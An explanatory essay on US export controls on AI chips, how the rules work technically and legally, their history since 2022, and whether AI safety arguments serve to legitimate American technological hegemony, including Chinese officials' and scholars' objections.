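# US AI chip controls, AI safety arguments and the charge of technological hegemony

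## What are AI chip controls, and what does the charge of hegemony claim?

AI chip controls are government restrictions on selling, shipping or renting out the specialised processors that developers use to train and run advanced AI systems. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. It began in October 2022 by restricting sales to China, and has since extended the controls to other countries, more chipmaking equipment and, in November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules.

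Successive US governments have justified the controls on national security grounds. Some researchers and policy analysts also offer a safety rationale, arguing that advanced AI could do great harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control, and that limiting access to chips can reduce that harm. Critics in China, in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) and among people who fear concentrated power reply that this argument makes American dominance over AI seem respectable. They usually call that dominance hegemony, a word that can carry several different accusations. Judging any of them requires some knowledge of the chips and the law.

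### The chips and their makers

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and adding up the results. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics, suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once. Newer GPUs also have circuits just for matrix arithmetic. The first such circuits in Nvidia's chips, which date from 2017, each performed 64 multiply-and-add steps in every tick of the chip's clock, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They calculate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a precision common in AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. If a country may import only chips below a fixed limit, the chips it can import therefore fall further behind the best ones each year, even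 if nobody tightens the rule.

Very few firms can make the best chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Developing those machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a new entrant cannot quickly replace supplies that a government blocks.

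Those market shares are some years old. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have since narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not enough to shift the market much. China's Huawei also has its own AI chip line, Ascend, which BIS judged in May 2025 to have resulted from violations of US controls.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Researchers call the computing power used for AI "compute", and they call using access to it as a policy lever "compute governance". Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a better lever than the other technical ingredients of AI.

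- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and facilities on that scale are hard to hide. Some could still sit underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it.
- It is excludable. A user must own a chip or rent time on one, and whoever holds the chip can refuse. Data and algorithms, once published, cost almost nothing to copy.
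- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- Its supply is concentrated, in the hands of the few firms described above.

None of the four properties ties control over chips to a particular purpose. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and geopolitical competition as goals that governments pursue through compute. Much of the dispute over hegemony starts from the fact that a government that can keep chips from a reckless developer can use the same means to keep them from a commercial rival.

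To draw a line between permitted and restricted chips, US rules rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The regulation's formula, as the Compute Law Blog gives it, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-accumulate operations per second, added up over all the processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each operation separately, which manufacturers' published speeds usually do already. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 has the same processing performance, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives the H100 a TPP of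 about 15,800, more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. TPP is also used to measure whole data centres. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined TPP of roughly 760 H100s.

Chipmakers have an incentive to design around any such threshold. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with a slower connection between chips, 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which kept them outside the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023. It also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not match one restricted chip by wiring together many small ones.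 TPP still leaves out memory, so the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, has the same score as the H100.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the controlled items, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain destinations. For some destinations, BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective ban.

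US export controls cover goods shipped from the United States and also foreign products that contain more than a small share of US content. The foreign direct product rule is more important for chips. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that, under this rule, a product made entirely outside the United States can fall under US law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made with equipment that is itself such a product.

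Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an advanced AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Neither company is American, and the chip never enters the United States. TSMC still needs a US licence to ship the chip because its factory uses American tools, even if Taiwanese law allows the shipment. Few producers can avoid the controls by switching suppliers, because all high-end chips had some direct or indirect connection to the United States when the first controls appeared, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the October 2022 rule.

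According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei and again in 2024, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under the controls. Washington also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the same report. The system therefore works partly by legal compulsion and partly by agreement with allies, and this mixture matters for what hegemony means.

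### The main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, pursued "in fits and starts". Some changes came without a new rule. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department published guidance on its website stating that licence requirements also apply to the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. In September 2025 BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it within weeks.

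| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First China-wide controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | Simpler performance thresholds; licence requirements for more countries | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory; wider foreign direct product rule | Congressional Research Service |
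| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with three tiers of access to chips; never enforced | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule: factories must presume that advanced chips fall under the controls | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| August 2025 | BIS approves two weaker US chips for China, with 15% of proceeds to go to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
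| September 2025 | Affiliates rule; suspended from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 | Federal Register |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class sales to China, alongside a 25% import tariff | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2026 | Guidance on China-headquartered firms abroad | Bloomberg Law |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies; AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Morrison Foerster |

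### Hegemony, legitimation and securitisation

In everyday speech, hegemony means domination. China's commerce ministry seems to have meant it in this sense in July 2026, when it called proposed US investigations and sanctions against Chinese AI companies a typical example of "AI hegemony". According to Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28)* (2026), the ministry complained of double standards and of measures without a factual or legal basis.

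Scholars of international relations often use "hegemony" more narrowly. Robert Cox, in *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983), borrowed the term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who had asked why subordinate classes so often consent to their position. For Cox, a state becomes hegemonic when it founds and protects a world order that most other states can regard as compatible with their interests. The hegemonic state holds force in reserve, and other states partly accept its dominance because its rules appear to serve everyone.

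That acceptance needs reasons, and supplying them is called legitimation. Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs's *Rhetoric, Legitimation, and Grand Strategy* (2015) uses the term for the public justification of policy to the audiences whose support the policy needs. Legitimating an exercise of power means making it appear justified to those who carry it out or are subject to it. The reasons may be sincere or cynical, good or bad.

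*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes securitisation as a process in which a speaker presents an issue as an existential threat and thereby claims the right to exceptional measures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The October 2022 controls partly fit this description. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed them before inviting general public comment. When companies objected, BIS replied that national security had required speed, since a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The theory concerns how an issue comes to count as a matter of security, so applying it to the controls does not imply that the threat was imaginary.

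### Three claims inside one charge

Critics who speak of hegemony often conflate three claims. The claim about motive is that US officials impose the controls to dominate. The claim about effect is that the controls entrench American dominance, whatever anyone intended. The claim about legitimation is that the language of safety makes this dominance acceptable to people who would otherwise resist it.

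Officials have cited both security and US technological leadership as reasons for the controls. In explaining the 2022 controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited China's military modernisation, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction, as well as the view of Congress that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, BIS has described chip subsidies at home and controls abroad as a single policy that protects security while promoting US leadership. A government can hold both aims at once, and a rule can have several authors. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November 2026 rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Quotations alone are therefore unlikely to settle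 the question of motive. Better evidence would come from cases in which officials had to choose between safety and national advantage.

Testing the claim about effect requires measuring who has how much compute, at what price and from whom. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and estimated that a proposed change in US policy could cut it to 3.54 times. The controls can therefore make a large difference to what a restricted country may buy. Establishing that they entrench American dominance over time would also require a comparison with a world without controls, in which Nvidia and TSMC would still have had most of the market. It would also require knowing how far the controls push China to build a rival industry, as some people whose views the Congressional Research Service summarises believe they do.

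Evidence on legitimation is harder to collect, because it concerns why people go along with a rule. Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) separates three reasons for obeying: fear of punishment, self-interest and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. Only the last is legitimacy. If a Malaysian data centre complies because it fears losing its supply of Nvidia chips, safety language is not the reason it complies. The claim that safety language legitimates the controls gains support if allied governments, companies or researchers back them for safety reasons and would otherwise withdraw that backing. However, the purposes set out at the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concern a rival state's misuse of AI for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and leave out accidents and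 loss of control. If fears of accidents and loss of control help to make the controls acceptable, researchers and advocates outside the agency may be doing much of the persuading.

Refuting one of these claims does not refute the others. If every official who worked on the controls sincerely feared misuse and nothing else, the claim about motive would be false, but the controls could still leave most countries dependent on American suppliers. Officials could also have wanted dominance and failed to achieve it because their restrictions created the competitor they feared. Legitimation does not require bad faith either, because a researcher who honestly believes the safety rationale may win support for a policy that officials adopted for other reasons. If the controls do entrench dominance but other states comply only out of fear, the critics are right about domination but wrong about hegemony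 in Cox's sense, which requires some consent but no particular motive.

The safety rationale could also be right even if all three claims are true. A control that officials adopted for national advantage may still keep dangerous capabilities from someone who would misuse them, and an argument can be sound even if it makes a dominant state's power easier to accept. Determining whether chip controls reduce the risks of AI requires separate evidence.

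## How did an argument about AI safety become an argument about who may have chips?

Critics who charge that AI safety makes American dominance look respectable rely partly on a historical account. In this account, people who feared that anyone might misuse AI came to fear that China would, and the remedy they favoured became a tool of rivalry between the US and China. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, gave a detailed version in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). Triolo opposes the controls, which he thinks have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and made conflict over Taiwan more likely, so each step in his account needs checking.

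### Triolo's account

Triolo finds two sources for the controls. One is compute governance. The other is the belief, which he says US policymakers widely adopted, that the United States could hold back a rival through "choke point" technologies, meaning inputs that the rival cannot easily get elsewhere. His sequence runs as follows:

1. Researchers worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, including by terrorist groups. Triolo credits Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with indirectly seeding some of their ideas about controlling strategic technology.
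2. Some of them identified compute as a point of control. Triolo cites a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark.
3. In 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or might be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.
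4. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, tied advanced computing to national security in a speech. The first China-wide chip controls followed in October.

Triolo also names the institutions that he thinks brought the argument into government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was an early source of the idea that choke points could slow China's AI development. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major donor to CSET, and several former CSET staff later drove export control policy in the White House and the Commerce Department. Moskovitz and another donor, Jaan Tallinn, were also early funders of Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI executives founded in 2021 with a mission centred on safety. Triolo describes both donors as prominent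 in effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to preventing existential catastrophes.

### How well the links hold

The link to Bostrom is weak. Triolo's own footnote quotes a passage in which Bostrom judged that a small group was more likely to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. That is closer to a reason to doubt that compute is the decisive choke point.

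The link through people and money is stronger. Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. Liu also confirms that Open Philanthropy funded CSET. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so the magazine has no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

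Shared careers and funding show that ideas could have travelled from safety researchers to officials, but not which ideas did. Matheny had also worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and was mainly concerned with competition with China. On 30 September 2022, a week before the controls, Chhabra, then an official, was asked how the administration thought about technology competition, and he pointed to Sullivan's speech (Brookings, 2022). He later joined Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he said the company emphasises export controls because hardware is America's advantage for the next several years.

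Triolo's date for the turn to China also seems too late. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited earlier restrictions of its own. In 2015 it had restricted organisations connected with Chinese supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. It added five more organisations in 2019, citing very powerful supercomputers and military ties, and seven in April 2021. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 Schmidt's commission recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Safety researchers may have narrowed their attention to China in 2021 and 2022, as Triolo says, but by then the United States was already restricting Chinese computing.

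### What officials said the controls were for

Sullivan spoke on 16 September 2022 at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022). The group had just published a report describing a fierce technology competition with China and a contest between democracies and autocracies. Sullivan had framed technology as a test of democracy against autocracy a year earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021).

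The later speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), covered investment, talent, alliances and the protection of technology, where Sullivan announced a change of doctrine. The United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The old doctrine had let a rival keep buying better technology as the frontier moved, provided it stayed behind, but now the size of the gap was itself a goal. Sullivan also said the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had proved that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces.

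Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its concerns about China's armed forces, weapons and surveillance. China, it wrote, was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also held that China's ability to make advanced computing chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests, whatever their use. One official added in the press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that US technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation".

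A count of three words gives a rough picture of the reasons in these documents.

| Document | "Safety" | "Military" | "Leadership" of the US in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by Sullivan, September 2022 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Background section of the rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

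The word "safety" is missing from the rest of the rule's explanatory text as well. Counting words is a crude test, partly because officials can discuss a safety concern in other words. The text does include one part of the safety rationale, since designing weapons and surveilling citizens with AI are both forms of misuse. It does not mention accidents, loss of control, or misuse by anyone outside China. BIS also had a legal reason to write the rule this way. It controls exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so an official who feared runaway AI might have left that fear out. Sullivan was under no such constraint in a speech, and he did not mention runaway AI either.

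Biden's senior officials reportedly showed a similar emphasis in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account of background conversations with them. According to Axios, they had concerns about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The reporters were paraphrasing anonymous officials and describing the administration as a whole, so their account cannot establish why BIS wrote a particular rule. Still, it supports the critics' claim about motive more directly than anything in the rule.

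Triolo disputes the military justification. He argues that civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces build China's most advanced models, and that weapons modelling on supercomputers is far from the frontier of Chinese AI. If he is right, the official case was weaker than BIS believed, but that would not mean safety was the real reason.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

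In 2024, two years after the first controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked safety to national advantage much more openly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that The Cairo Review reproduces, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

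Amodei then described a stick, military superiority achieved with AI, and a carrot, a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. According to Transformer, Amodei credited this "entente strategy" to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded.

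The argument depends on the premise that powerful AI is most dangerous in the hands of autocracies. If that is true, keeping chips from them and staying ahead of them both reduce harm, so the same policy serves both safety and US advantage. But if the main danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, the nationality of the leading developer matters much less. A lead would then improve safety only if the leader used the time to make its systems safer, and a race could easily tempt it to do the opposite. Triolo quotes Amodei himself warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

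The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the same tension in the wider debate. People who fear losing control of AI want to slow down and act collectively, while people who see a race want their own country to speed up. The project observes that many leading figures want to believe both views.

Amodei's coalition, which would use both coercion and incentives, also comes close to hegemony in Robert Cox's sense. A defender could accept that description but argue that an order led by democracies deserves consent.

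Some of Anthropic's later arguments relied more on competition than on safety. Amodei said in September 2025 that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In May 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use, said that people had exaggerated the abilities of the Chinese company DeepSeek and that it was not a threat. He added that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Clark may have meant that a closer competitor would also be more dangerous, but the reason he gave was competition.

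Critics sometimes credit Anthropic with a large role in the policy. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026), the company and affiliated groups lobbied for strict export controls "with great success". The interventions that Triolo documents, the 2024 essay and a March 2025 submission to the White House, came too late to explain the October 2022 controls, but they could have helped to sustain or extend them.

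### The story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote a paper with Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell on how technology companies used the idea of a race with China. In an article for Transformer that draws on the paper, Liu traces the idea through newspaper advertisements, company submissions, congressional testimony and political campaigns. She notes what each speaker wanted from it and compares it with Chinese plans and spending.

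Technology companies and others cited competition with China in support of very different requests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one on using copyrighted material to train models.

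Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows companies citing rivalry with China when they ask for lighter regulation at home. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the "cold war" framing largely to the treatment of AI as a security issue, and reports critics' view that the framing exaggerates China's capabilities and serves commercial interests.

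Liu found less of a race in China than American speakers described. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and the government had made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as a state racing to build AGI would need to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is disputing the strong version of the story, in which China is racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. China does want to lead in AI, and Liu acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI.

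Companies that saw AI as a race drew opposite conclusions about chips. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Belief in a race therefore leads to chip controls only with further assumptions. According to Liu, these were that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Triolo traces the last idea, "decisive strategic advantage", to Bostrom, who had not applied it to rivalry between great powers.

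This links AI safety to chip policy more convincingly than Bostrom's remarks on compute do. According to Liu, though, the three beliefs became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the first controls were already in force. The beliefs therefore better explain why officials kept tightening the controls than why the controls began. Like much research on public rhetoric, the study can show what companies said and asked for, but not how far they persuaded officials who may have reached the same view independently.

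### A lead over rivals, from 1949

American officials were using export controls to keep a technological lead decades before anyone proposed them for AI safety. The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige describe this in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), reviewed at length in Phenomenal World. The Export Control Act of 1949 created the first peacetime US export controls. Western governments coordinated theirs through a committee known as CoCom, because a blockade of the Soviet bloc could not work while Western Europe kept trading with it. Daniels and Krige describe the goal as preserving the West's lead time over the Soviet Union.

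In 1976 a report for the Defense Department by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, shifted attention from how a buyer intended to use a technology to what military uses it might have. BIS reasoned similarly in 2022, arguing that because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, Americans who help make advanced chips there need a licence even when they cannot tell what the chips are for.

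The target of US policy has changed with the country's alliances. In the 1980s Japan, an ally, became the main rival in memory chips, and US officials began to treat market share as a matter of security. Meanwhile, they relaxed controls on China, which they wanted as a partner against the Soviet Union. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved China into its most liberal export category, and the value of approved export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985.

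The reviewer thinks that Daniels and Krige separate military from economic motives too neatly. Congress also passed the 1949 act to restrain inflation, and the dispute that came closest to defeating it was over edible fats and oils, so mixed motives are not new. Nor did critics need AI safety arguments to make the charge of hegemony. *Export Control as National Security Policy* (2023), written by a scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center for Issues in Science and Technology, describes export controls as tools "in service of US hegemony" and criticizes them for restricting users instead of harmful uses. It discusses the October 2022 controls without mentioning AI safety researchers.

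### Cause, accompaniment or later addition

The safety argument probably did not cause the October 2022 controls, since the evidence suggests that officials would have imposed them without it. The United States had restricted Chinese supercomputing since 2015 and had pursued technological leads over rivals since the 1940s. Sullivan and BIS justified the controls by citing military power and leadership, reasons that would have been familiar to Cold War officials.

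A smaller causal role is plausible. The controls singled out AI chips a month before ChatGPT made the technology famous, and some of the people shaping the policy had thought about advanced AI for years. They may have influenced the timing and the choice of target, although BIS's concern with supercomputers and weapons design could account for much of both. Internal documents from 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence.

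Some of the people involved in the first controls were most likely concerned about safety, but the public argument linking safety to an American lead seems to have come later, largely from companies and researchers. This counts against the simplest version of the critique, that officials used safety as a pretext in 2022, because Sullivan and BIS justified the controls in public without citing safety.

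## What do Chinese officials, scholars and engineers object to?

US officials defended the first chip controls by citing military power and technological leadership. Chinese officials have mostly responded in the same terms, disputing what counts as a threat to national security and how far US law may reach. Chinese scholars have looked more closely at how arguments about safety merge with arguments about security, and at whether Washington objects to Chinese controls that resemble its own. A rebuttal that circulated among Chinese engineers in 2025 argues instead that the controls cannot achieve their purpose.

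### What the official phrases allege

Chinese official statements repeat a few set phrases, including the charge that the United States is "overstretching national security", which some translators render as "generalising" it. The phrase implies that a state may restrict trade when its security is really at stake, but that the United States now treats ordinary commerce and research as threats. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, made this charge against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, according to Bernama's *China To Take Actions To Safeguard Interests Against US AI Restrictions* (2025). He repeated it in November 2026, when the United States restricted computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has also made a legal claim. It said in September 2025 that US measures against Chinese chips and AI "seriously violate WTO rules". World Trade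 Organization rules contain an exception for essential security interests, so this claim depends on whether advanced chips fall within it.

"Long-arm jurisdiction" is a term from American court procedure that Chinese officials apply to US rules binding people and companies outside the United States. They object partly that such rules harm other countries. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* reports MOFCOM's complaint that the AI Diffusion Rule created obstacles for third parties engaged in normal trade with China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because US officials see a high risk of diversion to China through those countries. "Long-arm" is a fair description of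 how the foreign direct product rule works, but the official statements mostly assume that this reach is illegitimate.

The broadest accusation is "hegemony", meaning that the United States uses its hold over technology to decide who may develop and what others may choose. According to People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), MOFCOM spoke of "AI hegemony" in July 2026 in response to threats of sanctions over distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), not in response to chip controls. That month, Congress was considering three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and science. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*,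 notes that the Trump administration was meanwhile loosening some restrictions, so the embassy was objecting to Congress more than to the White House.

The charge of hegemony fits US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips especially well. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced guidance that using these chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called this "hegemonic thinking" because it curbed other countries' freedom to choose alternative technologies, according to *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. BIS was telling buyers in third countries to avoid a Chinese product, which goes beyond withholding an American one, as the US does when it refuses to sell Nvidia chips. BIS issued the guidance because it judged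 that Huawei had obtained the chips through violations of US controls, but a buyer who had no part in those violations would still lose the main alternative to American supply.

The official statements are thinly argued. Officials give no test for where legitimate security ends, and they apply the same phrases to chip rules, blacklists, proposed laws and government purchasing. The US government itself gave better support to the charge of overstretching in 2022, when BIS objected to China making advanced chips at all, whatever their use.

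These officials endorse AI safety themselves and do not accuse the United States of using it as a cover. In October 2026 MOFCOM condemned a US order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, and promised in the same statement that AI would remain "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which makes it easy to endorse safety while disputing an American claim about security.

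### Xiao Qian on security and access

Xiao Qian's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, an April 2026 essay in the South China Morning Post, discusses the relation between safety and security. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Like MOFCOM in July 2026, Xiao was writing about distillation, but the argument also covers export controls.

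Developers commonly use distillation to make models smaller and cheaper. Its legal status is unclear, and American firms have used similar methods on one another. Some US policymakers and companies then turned a technical question into one of national security by arguing that distilled models could be used for cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes. Xiao sees the same change in US policy as a whole. In this account, Washington once concentrated on ethical risks and algorithmic harms. It still talks about safety, but that talk has become "increasingly fused with national security considerations".

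Xiao suggests that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models may explain the urgency. Staying ahead no longer seems enough, so slowing competitors becomes "an equally important objective". Export controls, standards and advisory bodies draw the leading American companies into this effort, and the companies help decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. Developing countries must then either join an ecosystem whose rules others wrote or spend heavily on building their own. As a result, governance is "no longer only about mitigating risks, but also about managing strategic advantage".

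Xiao calls this securitisation. Of these Chinese critics' arguments, it comes closest to the claim about legitimation, because it explains how a widely shared concern could win acceptance for a policy that serves one country. Xiao does not say the risks are invented, as the words "no longer only" show, and asks for a balance between security and openness.

Xiao's account, in which US policy moved from safety to strategic competition, fits the chip controls poorly, because officials justified the first controls without mentioning safety. It better fits the public debate around the controls, where companies such as Anthropic later tied safety to an American lead. Defenders of the controls would also object that Xiao says people reframed distillation as a danger but never says whether distilled models are dangerous. If they are, treating them as a security problem may be correct, even if it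 suits American companies.

### Cui Fan's legal comparison

Cui Fan, a professor of trade law and policy at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued from statutes and dates in a long October 2025 post about who had escalated the US–China dispute over export controls. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a translation as *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. On 29 September, BIS had issued its affiliates rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China announced wide controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for high-performance magnets, and applied some of the controls to goods made abroad. US officials called the move unprovoked. Cui replies, drawing partly on a comparison by Paul Triolo, that China had copied American instruments and used them more sparingly.

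| Feature | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on firms half owned by listed ones | Announced 29 September 2025 | Announced 9 October 2025, for rare earths |
| Control of foreign goods made with domestic technology | Since 1959, much wider since 2020 | First used October 2025 |
| Share of domestic content that brings a foreign product under control | Usually 25% or 10%; 0% for the October 2022 China controls | 0.1% of value, for listed rare earth items |
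| Controlled items | More than 3,000 | Just over 900 |
| Listed organisations from the other country | About 1,100 in mainland China | 74, some with measures lifted or suspended |
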